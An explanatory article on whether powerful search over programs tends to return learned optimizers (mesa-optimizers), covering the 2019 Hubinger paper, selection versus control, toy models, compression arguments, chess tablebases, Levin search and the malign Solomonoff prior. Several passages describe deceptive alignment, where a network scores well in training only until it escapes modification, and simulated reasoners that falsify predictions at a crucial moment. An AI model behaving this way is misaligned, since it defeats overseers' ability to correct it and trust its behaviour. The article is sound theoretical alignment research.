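# Why strong search over programs is expected to return optimizers

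## What the claim says and where it came from

In machine learning, learned optimization occurs when an automated search for a good program returns a program that itself works by searching. Engineers make most of today's AI systems by writing a scoring rule and a procedure that searches an enormous number of possible programs for one that scores well. They then use whatever program it finds. That program may sometimes work by rating possible moves or plans and acting on the best. For about a decade, researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend) have debated the stronger claim that a powerful search over a rich enough set of programs tends to return a program of this kind. Many proposals for building safe AI include a step of the form "find the program that does best at X", so it matters what sort of program that step is likely to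 return.

### A search for a maze solver

Suppose a programmer sets up a search for a program that can solve mazes. The search generates candidate programs, runs each one on a collection of mazes, and counts how many it solves. It then makes small changes to the best candidates and repeats the process.

Which program scores best depends heavily on the collection of mazes. If there is only one maze, a fixed list of turns gets a perfect score. If there are a thousand, a program could store a list for each and still score perfectly, but it would be very long and would fail on a new maze. A program that keeps one hand on the wall needs far less code and works in any maze whose walls are all connected, without comparing routes. But if the goal is in the middle, among free-standing walls, that program can circle forever.

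Another candidate program reads a map of the maze. It marks the start, then every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal, then traces the shortest route back. This program solves every solvable maze, including mazes drawn after the programmer ran her search. It contains a small search of its own that, like hers, goes through options and keeps one that meets a criterion. According to the claim, programs like this should increasingly beat stored lists and hand-on-the-wall rules as the mazes become more varied and the programmer's search more powerful.

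### Optimizers and bottle caps

The programmer's outer search is a *base optimizer*. In current machine learning, the base optimizer is usually gradient descent, which nudges a neural network's numerical weights in the direction that improves the score. A base optimizer's *program space* is the set of programs it can return, and the space is rich if it contains general algorithms, including search. A *policy* is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Quite different programs can share a policy, at least for a while. On the thousand training mazes, for example, the stored lists and the map reader may make exactly the same moves.

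The usual definition of "optimizer" in this debate comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of options (outputs, plans, strategies, policies) for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. Gradient descent and route planners both qualify.

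A bottle cap reliably keeps water in, but it is not an optimizer, because it compares no alternatives. The optimizer was the person who designed the cap by going through possible ways to close a bottle. Hubinger and colleagues put ordinary image classifiers in the same class as the cap, because training reduced their error but they do not, in general, search for anything when they process a picture. Good performance therefore shows that an optimizer was involved, but not whether it ran only during training or also runs inside the finished program. For some program spaces, the answer is clear in advance. For example, a lookup table that learns a separate output for each input can never be an optimizer, however long it is trained.

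When a base optimizer returns another optimizer, each has its own objective. The base objective is the score that the programmers chose. The learned optimizer's objective is whatever criterion it uses internally to rank its options, and nobody wrote that criterion down. Hubinger and colleagues called the learned optimizer a "mesa-optimizer", using a Greek-derived prefix that they took as the opposite of "meta", because it sits one level below the base optimizer and a meta-optimizer would sit one level above. If the algorithm that a network runs is a search, the mesa-optimizer is the network itself, and they warned against picturing it as a little agent inside the network.

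In 2021, on his AI safety podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan pressed Hubinger on why an optimizer should be defined by its internal workings. Filan pointed out that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour and that researchers could say very little about how networks work internally, so a behavioural definition might be easier to reason with. Hubinger accepted the premise but answered that behaviour in training cannot distinguish a network that searches from one with a large stock of heuristics (rules that go straight from situation to action without comparing alternatives), although the two may behave very differently in a new situation. Which of the two emerges depends on the training process's bias towards some kinds of internal machinery over others, and nobody can ask how simple an optimizer is, or how easily gradient descent finds one, without some idea of what an optimizer looks like inside.

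That is a reasonable defence, but the definition is difficult to apply. Hubinger and colleagues admitted in 2019 that it would be hard to establish whether any given model was an optimizer, because networks were opaque and there was no general and precise definition of "optimizer".

### Selection and control

The definition also excludes much of what people would naturally call optimizing. Abram Demski (2019) responded directly to the mesa-optimization work in *Selection vs Control*, which proposed splitting the notion of optimization in two.

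A *selection* process, such as simulated annealing, builds a candidate, gets a rating for it, builds another, and after many rounds outputs the best one it has found. Bad candidates only waste time. A *control* process, such as a heat-seeking missile, uses sensors and fins to steer along a single path. The missile can't undo a trajectory, and each correction changes which corrections are available afterwards. A thermostat is also a controller. Demski counts plants as controllers too. A plant resembles a very complicated thermostat in that it achieves elaborate things in a difficult environment, although no part of it seems to represent a target. Even a missile that carries a small model of where its target is may steer by formula, without searching.

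The 2019 definition covers selection only. Of the maze programs, the map reader selects, while the hand on the wall is a crude controller.

Search and control are often nested. A chess program is a controller with respect to the game, since every move counts and none can be undone, but it chooses each move by scoring many possible ones. Demski observed that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it, which counts in favour of the claim. He also thought that systems start to look like agents before that stage, so a network could pursue a goal quite effectively without ever meeting the definition of an optimizer.

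Demski acknowledged that he had not drawn a sharp line between selection and control. He tried the quality of feedback as a criterion, but game-tree search gets poor feedback on each move and still looks like selection, while a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. He also tried asking whether only the end result matters or every step along the way does. Natural selection is a counterexample, because it is plainly selection but has no final output that the earlier steps merely served. He ended up considering that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system. This rough distinction still matters for evidence. An experiment in which a trained network steers competently towards a goal demonstrates control, but it takes further evidence to show that the network compares options before it acts.

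### Three ways to get an optimizer

A search can return an optimizer for quite different reasons, and an argument for one of them does not automatically support the others.

The clearest case is the map reader. Search is the solution to its task, or the core of the solution, so the base optimizer keeps it. Most of the theoretical argument concerns this case.

A program can also contain an optimizer because it models a person. People plan, so a program that accurately predicts a human chess player's next move or a human writer's next sentence may need to run something like their planning. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a good predictor of people might have to run something that works much like human judgment, with its own motives for favouring one choice over another, and that a system with this machinery could reuse it for its own choices. They added that the task need not mention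 people, as long as people produced the data. In these cases the optimizer may be only part of the program. A program that predicts a chess player's moves contains a process aimed at winning, but the program as a whole is aimed at predicting the player's moves correctly, including the blunders.

A reasoner might do its task well only because that serves some other goal. Jessica Taylor's *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017) gives an example, using "daemon", the older word for a learned optimizer. An agent wants a rocket that will reach Neptune. It can think about rockets, or it can simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens may have good reason to supply a rocket that does reach Neptune, but the design may still serve their values more than the agent's, for instance through robots included in the plan. On AXRP, Hubinger described a machine-learning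 version called *deceptive alignment*, in which a network with its own objective works out that training will alter it unless it scores well, so it scores well until it no longer has to.

This route requires much more than the other two. The program needs an objective that extends beyond the task, some understanding that a selection process is judging it, and the reasoning that connects the two. Paul Christiano's *Open question*, a post about whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can contain a daemon, points out that this reasoning is wasteful. If the daemon does complicated reasoning to answer the question "Should I predict well?", one could replace the reasoning with the answer "yes". The circuit would then be smaller and could never decide otherwise. So at least the pressure towards small circuits works against such reasoners, though Christiano has also argued that they are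 a problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that favours short programs and ignores how long they run.

### From a mailing list to "mesa-optimization"

The usual starting point is a message that Wei Dai sent to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence, on 31 December 2003 and later republished as *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*. Dai asked why humans are not "faithful servants of our genes", and answered that ideas now spread and change too fast for the defences that genes built into us. He expected a superintelligence to escape its designers' constraints just as easily. His argument is a precursor to the worry about what a learned optimizer aims at. It doesn't address how often a search produces an optimizer, because it starts from a case in which one already exists. Dai says that hardly anyone noticed the message, and that the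 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, probably reinvented the idea around 2016.

Nick Bostrom made a different version of the argument in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He was answering the proposal, associated with Holden Karnofsky, then of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that advanced AI could remain a mere tool like Google Maps, which scores routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. In passages that Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* reproduces, Bostrom imagined a programmer who specifies only what counts as success and leaves the software to find a solution. He argued that if the search is sophisticated enough, it will include ways of managing which areas it explores, what data it gathers and how it uses computing power. The machine may then "begin to seem less like a mere tool and more like an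 agent". It might, for example, find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers. Bostrom was describing an agent that arises in the search process itself, whereas the later claim is that it arises in the program the search returns.

That step appears clearly in Arbital's *Optimization daemons*. Arbital was an explanatory website on which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, set out much of his thinking on alignment, and LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates the page to "probably" 2016. Its opening proposition is that a system under a large amount of optimization pressure can turn into an optimizer, with humans under natural selection as the example. It then asks for at least one of four conditions to hold wherever anyone, or any AI, applies such pressure:

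- The pressure is too weak to create daemons, and one can know this reliably.
- The solution space is too restricted to contain a daemon, however strong the pressure. A three-layer network without recurrence and with fewer than a trillion neurons would probably qualify.
- The AI that applies the pressure understands the problem well enough to avoid creating reasoning systems outside itself.
- Any reasoning systems that the AI does create share all its goals and safety properties, down to the same shutdown button.

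The claim applies only when the search is strong and the program space is rich. If the pressure is weak or the space is restricted, no daemon should appear by itself. The page gives no way to calculate how much pressure is too much, and it supports the general claim with a single historical example. Its author judged that the pressure was too weak in "all current systems", meaning those of about 2016.

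A commenter on Taylor's second post, *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system* (February 2017), objected to the generalization, saying that plenty of powerful optimization does not seem to create any optimizers. The commenter noted that the human brain's low-level visual system, for example, never seems to attempt a takeover.

Hubinger and colleagues dropped the word "daemon" in 2019 because it came from discussions of humans and evolution and carried anthropomorphic connotations. More usefully, they separated two questions that the Arbital page had treated as one: under what circumstances a learned algorithm will be an optimizer, and what its objective will be if it is one.

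### What the claim leaves open

A learned optimizer may have exactly the objective its designers wanted. Hubinger's example on AXRP is again a maze. In training, a green arrow always marks the exit, and the network learns to get there. If the arrow is then placed in the middle of a larger maze, a network that searches for routes to the exit will still go to the exit, while one that searches for routes to green arrows will go to the arrow. Both are optimizers, and the general claim does not imply that either is more likely. It also does not imply that an optimizer is dangerous, since a network that only searches over squares on a map can do little harm whichever objective it has.

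"Tends to" is also weaker than "must". Hubinger and colleagues wrote that some machine learning systems might produce optimizers and others would not, and gave tic-tac-toe as a task where simple rules already play perfectly, so search adds nothing. They called the conditions that lead to learned optimizers "very poorly understood". Two years later, Hubinger made a much stronger claim on AXRP, saying that learned search was something "you should actually expect" because search generalizes well to new situations and is a relatively simple procedure.

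## The argument from varied tasks and short programs

Hubinger's confidence on AXRP rested on two properties of search that he and his co-authors had described in 2019. Search can cope with situations that the base optimizer never encountered, and it takes little code. Each property supports its own argument for learned optimizers, and the two arguments together need six premises:

1. Reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum amount of optimization.
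2. The base optimizer can do that work while it selects the program, or the program can do it each time it runs.
3. The more varied the task, the more it pays to leave the work until run time.
4. Base optimizers favour short programs, and so favour one general procedure over a long list of particular answers.
5. Search is a short, general procedure.
6. The base optimizer can find a program that searches.

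If all six hold, a base optimizer working on a sufficiently varied task should tend to return an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) offered much of this as hypothesis, but some later writers have been less cautious. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, cites the 2019 paper for three "converging pressures" (compression, diversity and task complexity) that make learned optimizers likely in capable systems. It adds that encoding policies directly in a varied environment would take exponentially more parameters. The 2019 paper contains no such result. In its toy model, the resources needed to do without search grow only in proportion to the number of cases.

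### Where the optimization happens

Hubinger and colleagues measured optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of options. If one policy in 1,024 gets through a maze, finding it takes ten bits. A base optimizer that stops after seven bits still has eight policies left and no basis for choosing among them, so it may well return one of the seven that fail. To guarantee a certain score, it has to keep narrowing the set until every remaining policy achieves that score.

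The meaning of a halving is less obvious for a neural network. In the comments on the online version of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, one reader asked how many times gradient descent halves anything. The best suggestion was to compare all possible settings of the network's weights with the settings that do at least as well as the trained network. If one setting in 2^k does that well, training supplied k bits. This is imprecise, as its proposer admitted, because weights vary continuously and the set of settings is infinite. It also gives no number for an actual network unless someone can estimate how rare the good settings are.

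Optimization can happen while a model is being trained or while it runs. In 2019, developers typically spent far more computing power on training a model than on running it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expected the base optimizer to do most of the optimization in many systems and to return a network of finely tuned heuristics. Their exceptions were Go, chess and shogi, where the best programs ran a hand-coded tree search during play.

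They attributed the exceptions to the variety of positions in these games. A program that searches has to find a good move only for the current position, whereas the base optimizer has to find rules that work in any position. The program can also respond to a new situation immediately, while the base optimizer can only correct the program afterwards.

### The toy model

Suppose an environment contains N task instances, each of which requires a completely different policy. The base optimizer has P bits of optimization power, which Hubinger and colleagues took to be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. It can use f(x) of these bits to find a program that does x bits of search each time it runs.

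The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning the program's fixed responses. The base optimizer has to spread the tuning over all N instances, so each one gets (P − f(x))/N. Nothing dilutes the search in this way, because the program runs it afresh on whichever instance it faces. The total for each instance is therefore

(P − f(x))/N + x

Hubinger and colleagues assumed that the base optimizer picks the x that maximizes this total, within the limits that f(x) can't exceed P and x can't exceed what the program's computing power allows.

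One more bit of search adds 1 to the total and removes f′(x)/N from it, where f′(x) is the price of that extra bit. The gain and the loss balance when f′(x) = N. This makes sense, because N bits of tuning would also give each of the N instances one extra bit. Search is the better buy as long as the next bit of it costs less than N, so a more varied environment justifies paying for more search. (The balance point is a maximum only if each bit of search costs more than the one before. Otherwise the best choice is at one of the extremes.)

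As an example with invented numbers, suppose the base optimizer has 10,000 bits, and finding any search of up to 20 bits uses a flat 5,000 of them. The base optimizer should then choose all 20 bits of search or none. Each instance gets 10,000/N bits without search and 5,000/N + 20 bits with it.

| Task instances (N) | Bits per instance without search | Bits per instance with search |
|---|---|---|
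| 100 | 100 | 50 + 20 = 70 |
| 250 | 40 | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 + 20 = 25 |

Search does worse below 250 instances and better above. This threshold is the 5,000 bits the search takes divided by the 20 bits it delivers per instance, so it doesn't depend on P. It would be the same for a base optimizer with ten million bits, though one with 4,000 bits could not produce the search at all. In this version of the model, a more powerful base optimizer can produce a search that a weaker one can't, but the search is worth having only if the tasks are varied enough.

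The threshold arises because every bit of search uses the same amount of the budget. Suppose instead that f(x) = 50x², so that each further bit uses more than the last. The rule f′(x) = N then gives x = N/100. At N = 100 the best program does one bit of search, and at N = 1,000 it does ten, which uses half the budget. Above roughly N = 1,400, the whole budget goes to search. Up to that point, the amount of search rises smoothly with variety, without a threshold.

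It isn't clear whether a search algorithm improves the score gradually as parts are added or only once much of it is in place. Hubinger and colleagues suspected the latter might be true, which would make search harder to reach for a base optimizer that moves by small improvements.

### What the toy model takes for granted

Hubinger and colleagues called their simplifying assumptions "questionable", and three of them carry most of the weight.

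The first assumption is that the instances have nothing in common, so tuning for one is useless for the others. This is rarely true of real tasks. Suppose the 1,000 instances in the example fall into 50 families, and one policy solves every instance in a family. The base optimizer then has only 50 policies to tune. Each instance gets 200 bits without search and 120 with it, so search does worse. The result depends on the number of different policies the task requires, which can be much smaller than the number of situations it contains.

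One commenter made a similar point about pre-training, in which developers train a model on broad data before adapting it to particular tasks. The commenter noted that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, did very well on many tasks with the same policy of predicting text. Shared training of this kind becomes more worthwhile as the number of tasks grows, which is the opposite of what the toy model implies.

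Counting instances is difficult. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that one environment might have constant high-level features and random details, while another might have two very different kinds of instance that each vary little. It is hard to say which has the larger N. They therefore held variety constant at every level except one and considered what happens as that one changes.

They also assumed that the work needed to produce a search program does not depend on N, reasoning that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same wherever it runs. A commenter called this "blatantly false" unless only things resembling AIXI count as optimizers. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis and needs unlimited computing power. Practical searches depend on knowledge of the problem. For example, finding the longest route through a network of one-way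 links is hard in general but easy if the network has no loops. A program that exploits such facts has to contain them, so the base optimizer has to put them there.

One of the paper's authors conceded that an optimizer would be harder to build for some environments than for others, but expected environments to differ much more in how much optimization they need. The commenter had the opposite intuition "quite strongly", and the discussion ended without agreement. The published footnote now says only that the difficulty of building an optimizer should be "relatively independent" of the environment.

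The disagreement matters because a small dependence on N can change the result. If search requires the flat 5,000 bits plus 5 bits of information about each instance, it is better only above 333 instances, and beyond 1,000 a base optimizer with 10,000 bits no longer has enough for it. A stronger base optimizer would have enough, so power does matter here. If each instance adds 20 bits or more, search is never better, however powerful the base optimizer is.

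The third assumption is that bits from the two levels add up. Tuning narrows down a set of policies, while search narrows down a set of actions or plans in one situation, and a bit of one need not be equivalent to a bit of the other. The two may overlap: if a chess program has already been tuned never to give its queen away, a search gains nothing from using its first few halvings to rule out such moves. They may also reinforce each other, as in the strongest board-game programs, where learned heuristics guide the choice of moves to search.

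Another objection in the thread was that search generalizes well only when the program can tell which options it has, what each would lead to, and how good the results would be. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, had a perfect simulator because its designers gave it the rules of the game. The commenter pointed out that the teams who built systems for the video games Dota and StarCraft did not use AlphaZero's approach, and that those systems' performance seemed to come mostly from training. A learned optimizer has to learn its simulator as well as its search. If the simulator is poor in new situations, which is where search was supposed to help, 20 bits of search may improve the outcome by far less than 20 bits.

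So the model gives a coherent reason why variety would favour search, but it doesn't show that any particular task is varied enough. Even if all its assumptions hold, it doesn't explain why a very strong base optimizer would select a program that searches. Suppose that 20 bits are enough to solve any of 1,000 instances completely. A base optimizer with 20,000 bits can then solve them all by tuning alone. A program that searches would score equally well, so the score doesn't favour either approach.

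### The argument from compression

When two programs score equally well, the base optimizer's other biases determine which one it selects. Hubinger and colleagues thought that nearly all base optimizers would have some bias toward simplicity, although a bias toward programs that run quickly would work against this. When a task requires a complicated policy, a base optimizer biased toward short programs will favor a compact way to express that policy.

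A program can store its policy as a list of answers. If each answer takes *a* bits, *N* answers take *aN* bits. A program that works out the answers instead needs a model of the task, an objective and a search routine, with lengths *m*, *o* and *s*. Their total length doesn't grow with the number of instances, so the program that searches is shorter than the list once *N* exceeds (*m* + *o* + *s*)/*a*. As Hubinger and colleagues put it, the base optimizer only has to encode how to search for a policy, rather than the policy's details. A program that can identify the important features of its environment when it runs is shorter still, because it needs less prior information about them.

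This argument can work with a single task instance, unlike the argument from diversity. Hubinger and colleagues imagined a base optimizer that trains on a single long, complicated maze. Suppose the route passes 20,000 junctions with two ways on at each. Listing the turns takes 20,000 bits, or 2,500 bytes. A competent programmer can write a route finder in a few hundred bytes, and it would be no longer for a maze a hundred times the size, because the program receives the map as input and the map doesn't count towards its length. A base optimizer with a strong enough preference for short programs might therefore return something that can solve every maze, even though it was trained on only one.

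The argument from compression requires a task with structure that a program can exploit. If someone trains a classifier on pictures with random labels, no procedure can work the labels out, so the program has to store them. This requirement is in tension with the toy model, in which instances share nothing that tuning could use. Both arguments fit tasks where the details vary endlessly but the rules stay the same, such as mazes and board games. Every case then needs its own answer, but the same model, objective and search routine work for all of them.

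### Chess endgames as a test case

Chess endgames allow a direct comparison because programmers have produced both the list and the short program that generates it. The list is a tablebase, a file that records the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data* (Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues) gives the size of the full set of tablebases for up to seven pieces as 17 TiB, about 19 trillion bytes, in the widely used Syzygy format.

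Eight-piece tablebases need far more storage. *Op1*, an announcement by the chess site Lichess, describes a 63 TiB tablebase that covers only some eight-piece positions. The programmer who created the Syzygy format estimated in 2026 that the complete eight-piece set would take 1.5 to 2 petabytes, in 2,520 tables. The real problem, according to syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, is "who wants to host 2 PB of data".

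A very short program can generate such tables. H.G. Muller's *A Simple EGTB Generator* (2006) is a few hundred lines of C that solve any ending with three to five pieces and no pawns, and the user chooses the pieces by changing a few settings. All three parts of the compression argument are easy to find in the code. The model is a list of the steps that each kind of piece can take, and the objective is to capture the enemy king. The search routine starts from positions in which White captures the king and works backwards, recording each position from which White can force a win and the number of moves needed. The table for a single five-piece ending has 2^28 one-byte entries (256 MiB) and took a few minutes to build in 2006.

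Muller wrote the generator so that his chess engine, Usurpator, could build tables as needed during a game instead of storing them in advance. This is a slightly odd kind of search, because the generator solves a whole ending before it gives the answer for one position, and it needs enough memory to hold the result. Still, it compares moves by an explicit criterion, as the 2019 definition requires.

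Each extra piece multiplies the size of the tables, while the rules, the goal and the method of working backwards barely change. The running time also grows, and a measure of program length alone does not include it. After building two eight-piece tables, syzygy estimated that the largest ones without pawns would take about twelve and a half days each on a powerful desktop computer, and those with one pawn about a month.

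### Good heuristics are short too

A program that searches is much shorter than a table, but a table is the easiest alternative to beat on length. The base optimizer could also return a compact set of rules. In the one-maze example, if the walls are all connected, the shortest program is probably the hand-on-the-wall rule.

Gomboc and colleagues show how far a table can shrink without any search. They recorded the outcome of every position with three to five pieces in a flat file with a slot for every possible arrangement. They then compressed the same data in several ways, including as a decision graph. To look up a position in the graph, a program follows a chain of yes-or-no tests on where the pieces stand until it reaches the answer, without comparing moves.

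| Format | Disk space | Mean look-up time | What happens at look-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat file | 113,121 MiB | 1.2 microseconds | The program reads one entry |
| Decision graph | 1,377 MiB | 1.3 microseconds | The program follows yes-or-no tests |
| Syzygy | 378 MiB | 15.9 microseconds | The program tries captures and reads compressed data |

The decision graph is about 80 times smaller than the flat file and almost as fast. Part of that saving is easy to achieve, since over 90% of the possible arrangements are illegal or duplicate another by symmetry. The smallest format, Syzygy, includes a little search. When a capture is possible, the program works through the captures, so the file can hold a more convenient value than the true one. This fits the compression argument, but Syzygy also uses other chess-specific tricks. As Gomboc and colleagues pointed out, someone would have to remove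 the capture search, or add one to the other formats, to find out how much it contributes.

All of these formats reproduce the outcomes of perfect play, but few base objectives require perfect play. A beginner can learn to win with king and queen against a lone king from a few rules about driving the lone king to the edge of the board. These rules are very short, though following them may waste moves. Search is the shorter program only if m + o + s is less than the length of the shortest set of rules that reaches the required score. Neither of the 2019 arguments includes an estimate of that length for any realistic task.

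In practice, a chess engine plays almost as well without its tables. In the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), a user reported 50,000 fast games between two copies of the engine Stockfish, only one of which had the six-piece tables. The copy without them scored 49.82%, a rating difference of 1.26 points, which is within the margin of error of 1.46. This is more evidence against storing answers, but Stockfish combines a deep search with a finely tuned evaluation of positions, so we can't tell from this result which of the two made the tables redundant.

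One commenter on the 2019 argument claimed that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance, given a large enough network and enough training. Another replied with a made-up game in which players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and a cryptographic hash function scrambles the whole string after each turn. The first player wins if the string begins with a 1 in binary after ten turns. A hash function's output has no pattern that a heuristic could use, so the only way to play well seems to be to try out the possible continuations.

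The first commenter accepted the example and restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted having no definition of the word. Hubinger and colleagues used chess as their own test case. They thought a network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn to search to play well.

The sceptic also said that adding a small hand-written search to a set of heuristics always makes a stronger player, and expected the best chess program at any level of computing power to have both. That seems right. An exhaustive search from the opening position would take very little code but would never finish, so a usable search needs heuristics to guide it, and these take up space too. In a game like chess, the base optimizer therefore selects between heuristics alone and heuristics with search. Adding search improves the score but lengthens the program, so compression by itself no longer favours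 search unless it replaces more code than it adds.

### Memory, size, people and built-in search

Hubinger and colleagues discussed several other features of a training setup that could make a learned optimizer more or less likely. They argued for these effects informally, without a model like the one for diversity.

Programs with memory should be more likely to use search, because they can save intermediate results and return to them, which gives them more time to finish a long computation. A recurrent network, for example, passes information from one time step to the next, so it can spread its calculations over many steps. A network that must answer in a single pass has much less room to compare options.

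A larger network can represent more kinds of program, so it is more likely that some of them search. But it also has more room for stored answers and special-purpose rules, which weakens the pressure to compress. Hubinger and colleagues mentioned both effects without saying which is stronger. In their online version, they called the variety of procedures that a system can learn its "algorithmic range", but they changed the term to "model capacity" in the paper to avoid confusing machine learning researchers. A commenter objected that the terms differ, because a lookup table can have enormous capacity and almost no algorithmic range. Adding range should make search more likely, while adding only storage should make it less likely. The sceptic about chess predicted that if a trained network did run something like a tree search, a larger network with the same training would not.

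The presence of people in the task is the most speculative factor. One reader questioned whether a program could plan with the machinery it uses to model people, since a system that can reason about photosynthesis can't necessarily photosynthesize. Even with arithmetic, the machinery for reasoning about the rules may differ from the machinery that does the sums. A participant who defended the argument called it "pretty speculative" and thought it more plausible for distinctly human work, such as judging criminal cases or writing fiction.

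Programmers can also write the search themselves and leave the network to learn only the objective, or the heuristics that guide the search. The more optimization the built-in part does, the less the network gains from learning its own. The system still contains an optimizer, and its learned objective may still be wrong. But the programmers know where the search is, and one commenter argued that this gives them a better chance of inspecting or constraining the objective than if they had to find it among the network's weights.

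## What happens when computing time is limited

The argument from compression considers a program's length but not its running time. This favours search, which takes little code but often a lot of time. If programs can run without a time limit, search is very hard to beat on length. If every program has the same fixed time limit, a program that uses time to compare options has less left for everything else.

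### Levin search

In 1973, the mathematician Leonid Levin published a short procedure that solves any problem whose answers are easy to check. Mazes are an example, since anyone can follow a proposed route to see whether it reaches the goal. As Chedid (2017) describes it in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, the procedure starts with a budget of t steps and goes through all programs from the shortest upwards, running a program of l bits for t/2^l steps. With a budget of 16, a one-bit program gets eight steps, a two-bit program four and a four-bit program one. If a program produces an answer that passes the check, the procedure stops. Otherwise it doubles the budget and starts again.

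Suppose the fastest solver has l bits and needs T steps, including the check. Levin search gives it enough time once the budget reaches T × 2^l. Because the budgets double, the earlier rounds together take no longer than the last one, so the total is less than T × 2^(l+1). The multiplier, 2^(l+1), depends on the length of the solver but not on the size of the maze. Apart from that multiplier, Levin search is as fast as the fastest solver anyone could write, and it doesn't require knowing what that solver is.

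Levin search is an optimizer by the 2019 definition, and adding a maze checker makes it a complete maze solver with very little code. So if a base optimizer selects only for correct answers and short programs, a search program is always available for problems of this kind, and a program that doesn't search would have to be even shorter to be selected.

The multiplier doubles with every extra bit in the solver, which makes the procedure useless in practice. Suppose the best solver is only 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of text, and needs 1,000 steps. Chedid's bound is then about 2.5 × 10^33 steps, which would take a computer that performs 10^18 steps per second about 80 million years.

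*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) presents an algorithm that replaces the multiplier with a factor of five. It searches through proofs to find programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time. Hutter also showed that the fastest program for a function is among the shortest programs that provably compute it, which seems to remove the conflict between short programs and fast ones. But the algorithm has a long start-up time, which grows exponentially with the length of the proof it has to find. Hutter called the resulting bounds "tremendous". His result describes problems so large that any fixed start-up time is negligible, so it isn't useful for a network that has to answer in a second.

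### Solomonoff induction and the reasoners inside it

Solomonoff induction, the idealized prediction method that Christiano considered vulnerable to daemons, also has no penalty for running time. It uses every program whose output matches the data so far, gives a program of l bits a weight of 2^(−l), and predicts the next bit by weighted vote. A program ten bits shorter than another gets about a thousand times the weight, even if it needs billions of years to run.

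In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that some of the programs with a large weight would contain reasoners with their own goals. A few bits can describe a universe with simple laws, and a program with no time limit can run that universe until intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants might work out that they live inside one of the programs in somebody's predictor, and guess which part of their universe supplies the output. They could make that part match the data until someone relied on the predictions for an important decision, then change it to serve their own goals.

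Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, tried to estimate how short such a program could be. He used the Game of Life, a grid of cells with a simple rule for which cells live and die. He allowed a few bytes for the rule, eight for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and two for a way of reading the output, for a total of about 16 bytes, which he widened to a range of 10 to 1,000. He thought any program that fits the observations leading up to an important decision would need at least a million bytes anyway, so the reasoners would add very little to its length. The figures are guesses, and nobody knows whether eight bytes of starting pattern can produce intelligent life.

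In this argument, the predictor gives weight to a program that simulates physics, but not because planning solves the task. The planning happens in creatures that evolve inside the simulation.

*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, so reasoners inside a computer program can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could only study practical approximations. A practical method would favour fast programs and give hardly any weight to one that simulates whole galaxies before predicting anything. A commenter replied that the reasoners don't need to reproduce the whole method, just as an expert on a government panel can guess which signals will win the government's trust without creating a copy of the government. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, whose author had earlier rejected the argument,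 concludes that it has no obvious logical flaw but that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

The comments on that post also discuss a limited version that considers only programs of up to N bits that run for at most T steps. The time limit would usually exclude simulated universes, including our own. One participant thought a brute-force search through so many programs would plausibly find a better prediction algorithm, one that itself learns from data. The participant who had proposed the limits doubted this, because a general predictor has to find a hypothesis and then run it, so it will almost never be shorter than the hypothesis alone. The reply was that describing a moderately complicated world can take more bits than describing a general predictor.

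The argument from compression also applies with a time limit. The search favors a general learner if it is shorter than the particular answer it replaces and can still find that answer in T steps. A commenter on the earlier post added that a predictor that already used its computing time perfectly would be safe from daemons, since no program inside it could predict better in the time available. The predictors people build are less efficient, so a better learner could arise inside them.

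### The cost of search under a fixed budget

Ivan Vendrov argued in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) that the intuition behind the compression argument comes from how people write software. Programmers' time costs more than computers' time, so programmers look for the shortest program that works, and this is often a search. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting procedure, but it takes 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items.

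The amount of computation a network can use is fixed before training begins. Vendrov gave the example of 50 serial steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Gradient descent then looks for the settings that give the best approximate answer within those limits. Leaving some of the computation unused has no benefit, and search has to compete with every other use of it.

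Suppose a game-playing network can perform 100 million operations per move. It can use them all to judge the current position thoroughly, or it can examine 100 possible moves and use a million on each. The search is worthwhile only if the 100 crude judgments lead to a better move than the single thorough one. The limit on serial steps may be even more restrictive. If a map reader is limited to 50 steps and spreads outwards by one square per step, it can't get further than 50 squares from the start.

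Vendrov added three caveats. First, his argument applies to selection but not to control, so gradient descent could still produce networks that represent a desired outcome and steer towards it. Second, the argument is weaker in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. There may be no better policy to spend the computation on in these domains, so even a slight preference for simplicity could be enough to favor search. Third, humans are the standard example of a learned optimizer, but their design had to fit in a genome of limited size. This limit creates a pressure towards short descriptions that gradient descent seems to lack.

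The second caveat is a large concession, because the argument for learned optimizers relies on exactly this type of task. Vendrov's case is strongest for tasks like recognizing pictures or predicting text, which have many regularities a network can learn in advance.

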